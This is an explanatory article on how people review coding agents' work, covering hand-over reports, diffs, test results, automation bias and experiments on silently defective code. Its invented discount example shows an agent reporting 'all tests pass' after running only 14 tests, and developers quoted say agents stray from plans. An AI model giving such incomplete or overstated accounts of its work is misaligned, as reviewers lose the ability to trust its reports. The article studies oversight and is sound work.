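# Human review of agentic AI work: where it catches errors and where it only ratifies the agent's own report

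## What a human reviewer is given when an agent finishes a task

In human review of agentic AI work, a person approves or rejects what an AI agent has done before the work takes effect. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task, using tools to edit files, run commands and call other services. It may work for a long time without further instructions. Programmers use agents through products such as GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. When the agent stops, it hands over the finished work and its own account of that work. Approval can mean that the reviewer examined the work and found it sound, or only that the reviewer found the account plausible. In the second case, the reviewer would have approved a faulty change just as readily.

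### An ordinary hand-over

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop asks an agent to stop discount codes from applying twice to the same order. The agent reads the checkout code, changes three files, adds two tests and runs some tests. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone approves or rejects before it joins the shared code. The agent writes in the description that discount codes now apply once per order and that all tests pass. A colleague of the developer has to decide whether to approve the change.

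The colleague can look at four things. The report is the agent's own written account of its work, here the pull request description and in other settings a closing message or status update. The diff lists the lines that the change adds and removes. The agent wrote the new lines, but version-control software computes the list by comparing the repository before and after the change, so the agent cannot leave out an altered line. Test results come from small programs that run a piece of the code and compare the outcome with an expected value. Their worth depends on who wrote the tests, who chose which ones to run, and whose machine they ran on. The trajectory is the record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned during the run.

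Suppose the trajectory in the discount case shows that the agent first tried to run the shop's whole test suite, but the run stopped because it could not reach a database. The agent then ran only the 14 tests for the discount code, and all 14 passed. "All tests pass" is accurate for those 14, but for the rest of the suite it is an unverified claim, a statement in the agent's report that no recorded check supports and that may be true or false. Suppose also that the discount still applies twice when a customer goes back and edits the basket, and that no test covers this. That is a silent defect, an error that the visible tests do not reveal. The colleague could find it by trying the checkout, or by reading the diff with a good knowledge of the checkout, but not from the description and the 14 green ticks, which would look the same without the defect.

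An agent's report can differ from its trajectory because the two are produced differently. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the core of Codex as a harness, a program around the language model. At each step, the model either requests a tool call, such as a command to list files, or ends the loop by writing a message to the user. After a tool call, the agent executes the command, adds the output to the model's next input, and queries the model again. The trajectory therefore contains command outputs as the tools returned them, while the model writes the report at the end.

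A reviewer may also receive the agent's report in place of the outputs. A copy of Codex's instructions on the website Tech Dev Notes directs the model to open its final message with a quick explanation of the change. When the user asks to see a command's output, the model is to relay the important details or summarise the key lines, because the user does not see the output directly. A reviewer who asks for that output as evidence therefore receives more of the agent's own reporting.

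Copilot gives the reviewer more information. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the agent has its own temporary development environment, where it can run automated tests and linters (programs that flag suspicious or badly formed code) before it submits anything. Every commit message, the short note attached to a saved change, links to session logs that contain the agent's reasoning and tool use. The commits also carry the label "Verified", which refers to their digital signature and does not mean that the code works.

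By default, the repository's own automated checks do not run when Copilot submits changes to a pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person has to click a button to start them, because these workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets, and a change to the workflow files could misuse those secrets. Repository owners can switch this safeguard off. While it is on, the only test results available when the pull request arrives may be the ones from the agent's own session. Independent evidence, meaning evidence that something outside the agent's control produced or recorded, becomes available only after someone starts the checks. Even then, it may be only partly independent, because if the agent wrote the tests, it decided what they check, even though a separate server runs them.

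If a GitHub repository requires approvals, approval from the developer who gave Copilot the task does not count toward the required number, so someone else must approve. That person has no stake in the original request but may know less about what the developer wanted.

### Where the work stops for approval

A checkpoint is a point where work stops until a person approves. It can come before, during or after the work, and the reviewer has different material in each case.

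The reviewer approves a plan before the agent starts work. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes this step: the user asks for an implementation plan and reviews the approach before the agent writes any code. There is nothing to run or test yet, so the reviewer can catch only misunderstandings of the task, not coding errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. One gave the example of a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent writes the stop at T into the program as a fixed step, but the developer wanted a program that accepts the length of a stop as an input. A plan can expose that mistake while it is still easy to fix.

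At a checkpoint during the work, the reviewer judges a single action. OpenAI documents a Codex setting in which known-safe read operations run automatically, but commands that can change the state of the system, such as destructive operations on the repository, require approval. The reviewer sees one command and decides whether to permit it, usually without yet knowing what the finished work will look like.

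When an agent finishes a task, the reviewer usually receives a pull request, though a developer can now check the work before one is opened. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* explains that the agent can work on a branch (a separate line of development) and does not open a pull request unless the user asks for one. The developer reads the full diff, asks the agent for corrections, and creates the pull request when satisfied. The colleague who then reviews it may be the second person to see the change, or the first if the developer asked for a pull request in the original prompt.

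Some oversight involves no checkpoint. Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish four forms of oversight: a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. Co-planning and post hoc review roughly match the approval of plans and of results. A priori control consists of settings and standing instructions that a developer fixes before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. In real-time monitoring, a person watches the agent, which keeps working unless the person steps in. The developers in the study rarely did this, and the researchers suspect that the tasks were too small and quick to need it. They also caution that the division by time partly reflects their questions, which asked what people do before, during and after a run.

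### Ratification

The value of an approval depends on how likely the reviewer is to approve a correct change and how likely the same reviewer is to approve a defective one. If the two probabilities are equal, the approval adds no information to the agent's report and only ratifies it.

In a hypothetical example, an agent submits 100 changes, 20 of which are defective. The first three reviewers in the table approve every correct change and differ only in how many defective changes they miss. The fourth rejects one change in five at random.

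| Reviewer | Correct changes approved | Defective changes approved | Total approved | Defective share of approved work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Misses 60% of defects | 80 | 12 | 92 | 13% |
| Misses 10% of defects | 80 | 2 | 82 | 2.4% |
| Rejects one in five at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% |

In general, let d be the share of defective changes before review, m the chance that the reviewer approves a defective change, and a the chance that the reviewer approves a correct one. The defective share of the approved work is then

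d × m / (d × m + (1 − d) × a).

When m equals a, the two cancel and the expression reduces to d, so the approved work is exactly as defective as the submitted work. This is why the random reviewer achieves nothing by rejecting 20 changes. Those rejections happen to include 4 of the 20 defective changes, which gives the reviewer a detection rate (the share of defective items that reviewers catch) of 20%. A detection rate therefore needs to be reported with the share of correct work that the reviewer rejects.

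The comparison should also be between changes with similar reports. Suppose 20 of 100 changes are defective, and the agent reports that something does not work in 5 of those 20. The reviewer rejects those 5 and approves the other 95. The defective share falls from 20% to about 16%, and the reviewer seems to have caught a quarter of the defects, but the agent had already disclosed all 5. The reviewer only ratified the agent's reports, approving every change the agent presented as finished, including 15 defective ones.

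None of these quantities appears in a software project's ordinary records. The approval rate is the easiest figure to obtain, but it can be nearly the same for good and useless reviewers. In the table, the best reviewer approves 82 of 100 changes, and the one who approves at random approves 80. A low rate of faults in approved code can be due to the agent rather than the reviewer. If a better agent submits only 2 defective changes in 100 and the reviewer approves all 100, 2% of the approved work is defective, which is less than the 2.4% that the careful reviewer achieved with the weaker agent. Counting faults discovered later helps only in part, because the count omits those that nobody has found yet.

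Comment counts and review times only measure a reviewer's activity. A reviewer may leave ten comments on variable names and miss that a discount is applied twice, while a correct change may need no comments. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size had taken quite a bit of time, because code written by an agent was so much harder to understand. In that case, the review time reflects how hard the code is to read. Similarly, managers of industrial control rooms required operators to keep a written log so that they would pay attention to a steady process, but Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

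Experimenters measure detection by inserting known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers report. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising an automatic system's failure rate to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Similarly, reviewers who meet one planted error after another may become more suspicious than they are at work, which would make the measured detection rate too high.

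### Automation bias and complacency

Long before coding agents existed, psychologists and engineers had an explanation for why a person overseeing an automatic system might approve whatever it does. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote that designers of process plants and aircraft cockpits automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave a human operator to watch for problems the automation cannot handle. Citing earlier laboratory work on vigilance, she noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

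Bainbridge's further objection is that the operator has to check decisions the plant gave to the computer because it makes them better than the operator does. If human judgement was inadequate for making those decisions, she argued, it is no sound basis for accepting or rejecting them, and the monitor has "an impossible task". An operator who only watches also lacks a current picture of the process when an alarm goes off. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

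Only part of this carries over to the discount case. The half-hour limit applies more naturally to a person who watches an agent work or answers its permission requests, because a pull request waits until the colleague has time for it. The lack of a current picture carries over directly, since the colleague did not write the code and has to reconstruct how the checkout works. The impossible task carries over less well, because a person can often test whether a discount applies twice without being able to write the fix.

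Later research distinguished automation complacency, a failure to check an automatic system closely enough, from automation bias, a tendency to follow the system's advice over other evidence. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure after a run of correct performance. They reported that incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. In the discount case, a colleague who accepts "all tests pass" although the trajectory on the screen contains a failed run is showing automation bias. A colleague who never opens the trajectory because the description mentions no problem is closer to complacency.

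*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, whether they worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. If the same holds for code review, telling reviewers to be careful will achieve little, and neither seniority nor a second reviewer will be a reliable safeguard.

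Showing that the older findings apply to agents requires evidence from studies of agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the findings do apply, and that long use of agents wears down the skills a reviewer needs. Their position paper assembles other people's results and reports no new measurements. Some of its evidence on coding agents comes from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Passi co-wrote both papers, so the two do not count as independent support.

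The colleague may also miss the error for a simpler reason than inattention. If she receives only the description and the 14 passed tests, she sees the same things she would see for a correct change, so she has no ground for rejecting it, however alert she is. Training her to resist automation bias would not help. Running the full test suite would at least show her whether the agent's claim about the tests was true, but to find the double discount she would still have to read the checkout code or edit a basket herself.

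## A laboratory test with hidden defects

The colleague reviewing the discount change could have found the double discount by editing a basket herself. An experimenter who knows where the defect is can measure how often people run a test like that. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code, and recorded what each person did before handing the code over. In 71 cases the code had a defect but passed the supplied checks. Participants found and repaired the defect in 28 of those cases (39%).

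Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One would ask an agent to build something, try a few functions and carry on without reading the code. Another didn't realize they had stopped checking until an AI cited an article that did not exist. If people look closely only when something visibly breaks, they should miss faults with no visible effect more often than faults with one, so the experiment included both kinds.

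### The tasks and the agent

The researchers recruited 44 people, used six for a pilot and dropped two whose sessions were incomplete. The remaining 36 were aged 19 to 35. Six rated themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each participant had six short tasks, each requiring a single function of the kind a gym's booking system might need.

The participant asked the agent for the function, and the agent wrote it directly into the file. The participant could then read and edit the code, reopen a brief that listed all the requirements, run the code on their own inputs, and ask the agent more questions. Before they could move on, the code had to pass a set of checks that came with the task. The researchers told everyone at the start that these checks tested only the basics, and that code could pass them and still break a requirement. Because the checks did not come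 from the agent, a pass was independent evidence, but it was weak, and participants had to produce any stronger evidence themselves.

In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, the checks passed but the code contained a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement or appeared only with unusual input. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment beside them pointed out the problem. Participants worked through three tasks, one of each kind, and saw how those three solutions had fared. They then did three more, with the kinds in the same order. That order varied between participants. One silent-defect case has no usable data, which leaves 71.

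| Task | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts: merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merges classes that run back to back | One class that ends exactly when the next begins | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance: list who came to each class | Drops a member from every class after the first | A member who checks in to two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment: find each machine's current status in a log | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | Readings that are out of time order | 4 of 12 |
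| Waitlist: queue the requests, one per member | Keeps the first request in the list instead of the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Tags: merge duplicate labels, ignoring capitals | Separates them again in the final sorting step | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Billing: total each member's charges and refunds | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

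### From a passing check to a repaired defect

Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed each silent-defect case from the participant's messages to the agent, the code they ran, their edits and their returns to the brief. When an action's meaning was unclear, the researchers looked at video from the participant's smart glasses. They then recorded how far each case had got.

| Stage reached | All cases (71) | Round one (36) | Round two (35) |
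|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved it by this route | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Resolved it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Participants relied on the required checks alone in only six cases. Those checks passed whether the code was correct or silently defective, so these six approvals were ratification in the strict sense. In 23 cases, more than half of the 43 in which the defect survived, the participant checked further but only generically, by rerunning the example from the brief or asking the agent to "check" its solution without naming anything to look for.

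The billing task shows why generic checks fail. Suppose a gym charges a member £40 and later refunds it. The total should be zero, but the defective function ignores the refund and returns £40. Rerunning an example that contains only approved charges doesn't reveal the defect, because the function totals those correctly. A test with a cancelled charge covers one of the task's requirements but also passes, because the function is right to ignore cancelled charges. A single test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect. A test can separate defective code from correct code only if the two would produce different results, so the person choosing the test needs some idea of what could have gone wrong. Reading the refund logic would also have revealed the defect.

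One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the function ignored capitalization, tried it, and saw it fail. Others left this checking to the agent. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. Tests from the agent can be useful if the person knows what they cover. Otherwise, the agent that overlooked refunds when it wrote the function also decides whether any test includes one.

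In 40 cases the participant examined a risk that the requirements did raise. In five of these, it was a plausible risk other than the planted one. In the other 35, the participant produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those did not understand what it meant. The participant recognised the defect in the remaining 30 cases and failed to repair the code in four of them. A pull request reviewer who recognised the defect could have rejected the change without repairing it, but the experiment offered no way to reject.

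Two more participants resolved the defect without a targeted test. In one place the paper attributes both cases to reading and editing the code by hand, but in another it attributes one of them to a generic check. The counts for the intermediate stages are less certain than the final count because they depend on a researcher's judgement of what a message or a test was for. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

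### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived. In round one, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In round two, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Confidence averaged 4.08 on the Conflicts task, where 11 of 12 people handed over faulty code. A team would therefore have learned very little about which approvals to trust by asking reviewers how confident they were.

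Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, which was more informative. The average rating was 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for the others. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But the ratings did not work for comparing people, because those who habitually gave high ratings did not spend more time or run more tests than those who gave low ones. A rating can indicate that someone checked less than usual, but not that they checked enough.

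Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. Some of the extra five minutes went to repairing defects rather than checking for them. Participants also went without typing for 62% of the time in resolved cases and 43% in unresolved ones, which may reflect more reading and thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished resolved from unresolved cases.

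Programmers with more Python skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the figures for those two groups could easily shift in a larger sample. Experience with AI agents had no detectable link with resolving defects, so practice in delegating to agents evidently differs from practice in finding their mistakes.

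### After the results, and after a visible failure

Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in round one and 51.4% in round two. They checked about as often in both rounds, going beyond the required test in about 92% of cases. The clearest gain was in recognising a defect once the evidence exposed it, which participants did in 11 of 15 cases in round one and 19 of 20 in round two. After adjusting for task difficulty, Dissanayake and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in recognition and resolution, but not in the two earlier stages.

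By round two, participants had seen their results and had more practice. One said afterwards that failing a task they had felt good about suggested a "trap" in the questions, so participants could learn about the experiment as well as the agent from their results. Because everyone saw their results, there is no comparison group to show how much practice alone improved performance. Confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

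Experiments on advice from AI give some reason to think that the results mattered. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI adviser. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without the right answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. These were not programming tasks, and participants could not run a test to check the advice. But reviewers at work are often closer to the group without answers, because they learn that they approved a defect only if it later causes trouble and someone traces it back.

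A visible failure might also make people review more carefully. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure prompted closer scrutiny and that a single success was enough to end it. This resembles automation complacency, though in the older experiments complacency usually developed only after a longer run of correct performance.

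The evidence for such a rapid decline is weak. All 11 cases with a task in between came from the same six people, and the difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), though it persisted after adjustment for task difficulty. For those six people, the silent defect was also always in the last task of a round, when they may have been tired, while some of the 12 people in the other group encountered it earlier.

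The wider comparison shows no effect. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. (The two subgroups add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, a discrepancy of one case.) The comparison is also imprecise, because "before" appears to refer to the order within a round, so anyone who met the silent defect first in round two had already seen a visible failure in round one. If the short-lived effect is real, an occasional obvious mistake by an agent would make reviewers more careful with the next change but with little after that.

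### How much defective work would get through

The formula from the background section converts these figures into the defective share of approved work. As in the earlier example, suppose 20 changes in every 100 are defective, and suppose that all 20 defects are silent. Participants handed over defective code in 43 of 71 cases, so the chance of approving a defective change is 61%. Suppose also that they would approve every correct change. The defective share of the approved work is then

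0.20 × 0.61 / (0.20 × 0.61 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 13%.

This is nearly the same as the result for the invented reviewer who missed 60% of defects. The calculation assumes that participants who repaired the code would have rejected it as reviewers. If the four people who recognised the defect but failed to repair it would also have rejected the change, the result is 12%. The figure varies much more with the people and the tasks than with this assumption.

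| Cases | Defective changes approved | Defective share of approved work |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 13% |
| Round one | 72% | 15% |
| Round two | 49% | 11% |
| Beginners | 83% | 17% |
| Advanced programmers | 43% | 10% |
| Conflicts task | 92% | 19% |
| Billing task | 25% | 6% |

Review lowers the defective share from 20% to 19% when the defects are like the one in Conflicts, and to 6% when they are like the one in Billing.

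The assumption that participants would approve all correct work favours them, and the paper gives no figure to replace it. Each participant had two tasks with correct code, but the researchers do not report how often anyone judged that code to be wrong. If participants rejected correct code as often as defective code, they did no better than the random reviewer in the earlier example. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned experiment that would measure both false alarms and defects found when people review changes written by agents. Reviewers will see the diff alone, or the diff with the original prompt, a short rationale or the full session record.

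### Short tasks and planted defects

The 39% is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, and another six equally reasonable defects could have produced a quite different average. Without the Billing task it would be 32%, and without Conflicts 46%. The pilot had not revealed how much the results varied between tasks.

The tasks were also small and in some ways easier to review than ordinary work. Each participant had requested the work personally and had only one function to consider, with every requirement in the brief. A colleague reviewing a pull request has to work out what the developer wanted and how the change fits into code that may run to thousands of files. But the laboratory also made review harder, because participants had no prior knowledge of the code and little reason to care about it. One said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a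 serious one more.

A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and after round one participants had reason to expect more. This high rate may have made them more suspicious than they would be at work, the problem with planted errors noted in the background section. The researchers also wrote the defects, so these may differ from the mistakes agents make on their own. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in an experiment on automatic verification. The agent in that experiment produced no faulty programs, so detection could be measured only on planted faults, which may not represent real ones.

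Errors that look like correct work also occur outside laboratories. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies reported incidents involving AI agents and other AI systems. In 114 of the 152 incidents (75%) in which the system had less autonomy, the error was in a finished output that looked correct. The collection covers far more than software, and it includes incidents because someone failed to catch or repair the error, so it omits faults that people noticed at once. The 75% is therefore not a measure of how many of an agent's errors look like correct work.

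### Larger experiments

The closest thing to confirmation is a larger experiment on a narrower task. Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it is not. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions instead of the full code because they are shorter. Each participant judged up to ten assertions written by a language model, about half of them incorrect.

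Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and identified 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both, whether or not they had judged correctly. The gap was widest for a function that returns the values two lists share, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it would reject a correct answer if that list contained the number 1 twice. Only 10% of those who saw it recognised that it was wrong, while 92% accepted the correct version. As with back-to-back classes in the Conflicts task, the fault appears only with an input that the reader has to think of.

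The timing result also agrees with the smaller study, and it is easier to interpret because participants didn't have to repair anything. They took an average of 123 seconds when they identified an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. When the assertion was correct, right and wrong answers took about the same time.

Kaufman and Murali report both rates, so the calculation no longer needs an assumption about correct work. If 20 of 100 changes are defective and a reviewer judges them as these programmers judged assertions, the reviewer approves about 69 changes, of which 10 are defective. The defective share of approved changes is 15%, compared with 13% in the first calculation. It is higher even though this reviewer catches more of the defects, because the reviewer also rejects 21 correct changes. If the participants in the agent experiment had rejected correct work equally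 often, their figure would have been 17%.

The two experiments produced different results on skill. Kaufman and Murali found no sign that general experience, Python expertise or practice with assertions improved judgement. Their sample is more than twice as large, which counts against the link with skill that Dissanayake and colleagues reported. But judging an assertion mostly takes close reading, while the agent experiment also required people to devise a test, interpret the output and change the code. Python skill could well help more with those tasks.

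Some of the assertions came with a written explanation, as an agent's code usually does. The explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Participants made worse judgements when an explanation left out part of what the assertion required than when it was exact. These incomplete explanations also made participants more confident than having no explanation did.

Two further experiments planted faults in code but did not measure whether people found them. One of them, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of which was labelled as written by a language model. The practitioners spent longer looking at the labelled code, up to 60% longer where it was complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers use to gauge how closely someone is reading, did not change.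 Reviewers who spend longer on an agent's code may therefore not be inspecting it more closely.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) had by far the largest sample, 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author. Some engineers left no comment even on buggy code, and partway through the study the researchers made at least one comment compulsory. The researchers counted the comments but did not report whether any identified a bug.

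## How experienced developers shorten the review

Developers at work usually have more code to check than laboratory participants, and they decide for themselves how much of it to read. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and all but one used agents daily or several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, because developers elsewhere hesitated to discuss confidential work.

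The researchers identified four shortcuts. Developers treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did, treat passing tests as proof, skim the agent's summary and rationale, and trust the agent on things they don't know well themselves. The interviews contain no count of errors caught or missed, so the effect of each shortcut must be inferred from what the developer looks at and from separate experiments.

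### Production code and prototypes

Developers read the agent's code most closely when it would become part of an existing system. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," one said. In meetings, colleagues ask this developer how the code works and use the answers to decide how to connect other parts of the system to it. Another developer sometimes reviewed an agent's changes more strictly than a person's.

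Participants reviewed prototypes much less closely. A developer who only needed a demo was happy to let the agent "run wild". They still wanted a prototype to work, but cared less about how it worked. A prototype has few connections to other code, so a mistake in it can do little damage. That changes if someone later builds the prototype into a product, because code that nobody has read then becomes part of a larger system.

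The production tasks were also small. One developer said the agent typically finished them in a few dozen seconds to a minute, while another's prototype runs took 20 to 25 minutes. Reading every line is much easier after a one-minute run, and these developers might stop doing it if they gave agents longer production tasks.

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents about what the agents remember between sessions. Ten of these developers rarely reviewed the agent's code line by line and inspected it only when the results were wrong. A defect that produces no visibly wrong result would not prompt an inspection.

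### Why reading costs so much

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that code they had not written was slow to review. One compared it to handwriting, which people read faster when it is their own. A reviewer has to work out from the code why each condition is there, which the developer who wrote it would already know. Agents also produce a lot of code, so reviewers have more to work out.

The second cost comes from revisions. When a developer asks for a correction, the agent may also change things elsewhere, and developers felt they had to review everything again. A developer who rereads a 400-line change after each of three corrections reads about 1,600 lines in total. A diff between successive versions would reduce the rereading by showing which lines the agent altered, but the developer would still have to check whether those edits affect the unchanged code.

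Checking can be tiring as well as slow. A practitioner quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) felt that AI had made the work harder because they were accountable for the result and had to go through it line by line. In *When Help Hurts* (2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues tried to measure this burden in an experiment with 60 people. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, participants worked on three Python tasks under four conditions: with suggestions in the editor, with a chat assistant, with a structured way of prompting, or without AI. The three AI conditions used the same language model.

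AI assistance reduced the participants' workload, made them faster and improved the correctness of their code. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the amount of checking partly explained the rise. The researchers estimated the amount of checking from failures, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switching. Some of these would also increase if a participant were struggling with the task. The experiment covered assistants rather than agents that work alone, and the reported results do not link fatigue to missed errors.

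People may also underestimate the effort. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, gave 20 computer science students short pieces of Java code to read, some with access to a chatbot. The students pressed a button whenever a device on their arm or shoulder vibrated, which it did every three to five seconds. Slower responses indicate that the main task takes more mental effort. Students responded 11.2% more slowly when they had the chatbot, but did not rate the work as more demanding. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, after they lost access to the chatbot.

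Quiz scores were high with and without the chatbot, so the extra effort did not visibly harm understanding of these short programs. Tiredness could plausibly lead developers to take shortcuts, but neither experiment shows that it makes reviewers miss more defects.

### The plan as a record of the work

Five of the developers relied heavily on the agent's plan when they reviewed the finished work. One of them looks at the plan, objects to anything that seems wrong, and does not care how the agent reaches the result. This assumes that the agent followed the plan and carried out each step correctly.

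Reading the plan can expose a bad approach or a misunderstood request. In the discount case, a plan to limit each customer to one code would be visibly wrong, because the developer wanted to limit each order. But a plan to "check whether the order already has a discount" would look right even if the agent forgot to repeat the check when the customer edits the basket, or abandoned the plan halfway through.

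Developers in the same study knew that agents do this. One said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. Another had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently. That developer now settles the requirements, technical specification, interface design and implementation plan before the agent writes any code, and divides the work into tasks that the agent can "blindly follow".

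Such planning may well prevent mistakes, which would lower the share of submitted changes that are defective in the earlier formula. But it helps the reviewer identify the defective changes only if the reviewer compares the plan with the diff.

In a small observational study, *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent called Cline to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. Here too, all four paid the most attention during planning. Two looked away from the screen while the agent worked, and nobody changed the code once the spreadsheet came out right. None could later say how many functions the script contained, and only two could reliably summarise the first one. Someone who cannot say what a function does has not checked whether it works correctly, though forgetting the number of functions is not the same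 as missing an error.

### Passing tests as proof

One developer agrees on test cases with the agent, then has it run them and show the results, because results are easier to review than code. If a test fails, the developer knows where to look, but if they all pass, the developer has to assume that the tests cover what matters and that the agent reported the results accurately.

This shortcut catches any error that makes a test fail, including damage to older features that have tests. It misses silent defects by definition. Agreeing on the test cases beforehand is safer than letting the agent choose them alone, but the agent in this example still supplies the results.

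Another developer would go further and stop reading the code. People would instead review the tests, take full responsibility for them, and make sure they captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. The agent could then rewrite the program as often as necessary, as long as it passed the tests. The developer proposed this only if the tests were guaranteed to be good, and two others also stressed that the method depends on the quality of the tests.

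The assertion experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues gives reason to doubt that reviewers can provide such a guarantee. In one example, a function should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model wrote an assertion that if the function returns true, the list must contain two different numbers that are that close. This sounds right but has two faults. It checks nothing when the function returns false, so a function that always returned false would pass. It also ignores equal numbers. For the list [2, 2], the correct result is true, but the assertion would raise an error. An agent told to make every check pass might then break a correct function.

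Only 17.6% of the participants who saw an incorrect assertion for this function recognised that it was wrong. An assertion can also be correct and still miss most bugs, as the function that always answers no illustrates. Participants also rated how completely each assertion described what its function should do. For correct assertions, the correlation between these ratings and a measure of how many bugs each assertion could detect was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that programmers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but that sense is weak, and a reviewer who relied on it to approve a single set of tests would often be wrong.

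The researchers asked another ten programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. They considered an assertion wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of these they worked through an input that would make it fail. In 14 of the 18, they did so to confirm a suspicion they already had, so this is a poor way to find errors that arouse no suspicion.

Ordinary tests may be easier to judge than these assertions, which each state a rule for every possible input. A test that charges a customer £40, refunds £40 and expects a total of zero is plainly right. But a reviewer who approves the tests in place of the code also has to notice when that test is missing. In the laboratory, where the supplied checks had gaps of this kind, most of the silent defects survived.

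### Skimming the summary and rationale

Some developers skim the agent's output and explanations for anything out of place. Before submitting code, one developer looks at every method signature (a function's name, inputs and result type) and asks the agent whether any unexpected function is necessary. The same developer also reads the agent's reasoning and closing summary, and checks whether the reasoning matches the work. Another spot-checks whether the agent has overlooked an important file.

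These checks can reveal a missing file, a needless function or an explanation of the wrong feature. Developers who rely on them assume that serious mistakes will show at that level. In the discount case, the function that applies a code could have the same signature whether or not it allowed a second discount. The error would be in a condition in the function body, which the developer has not read.

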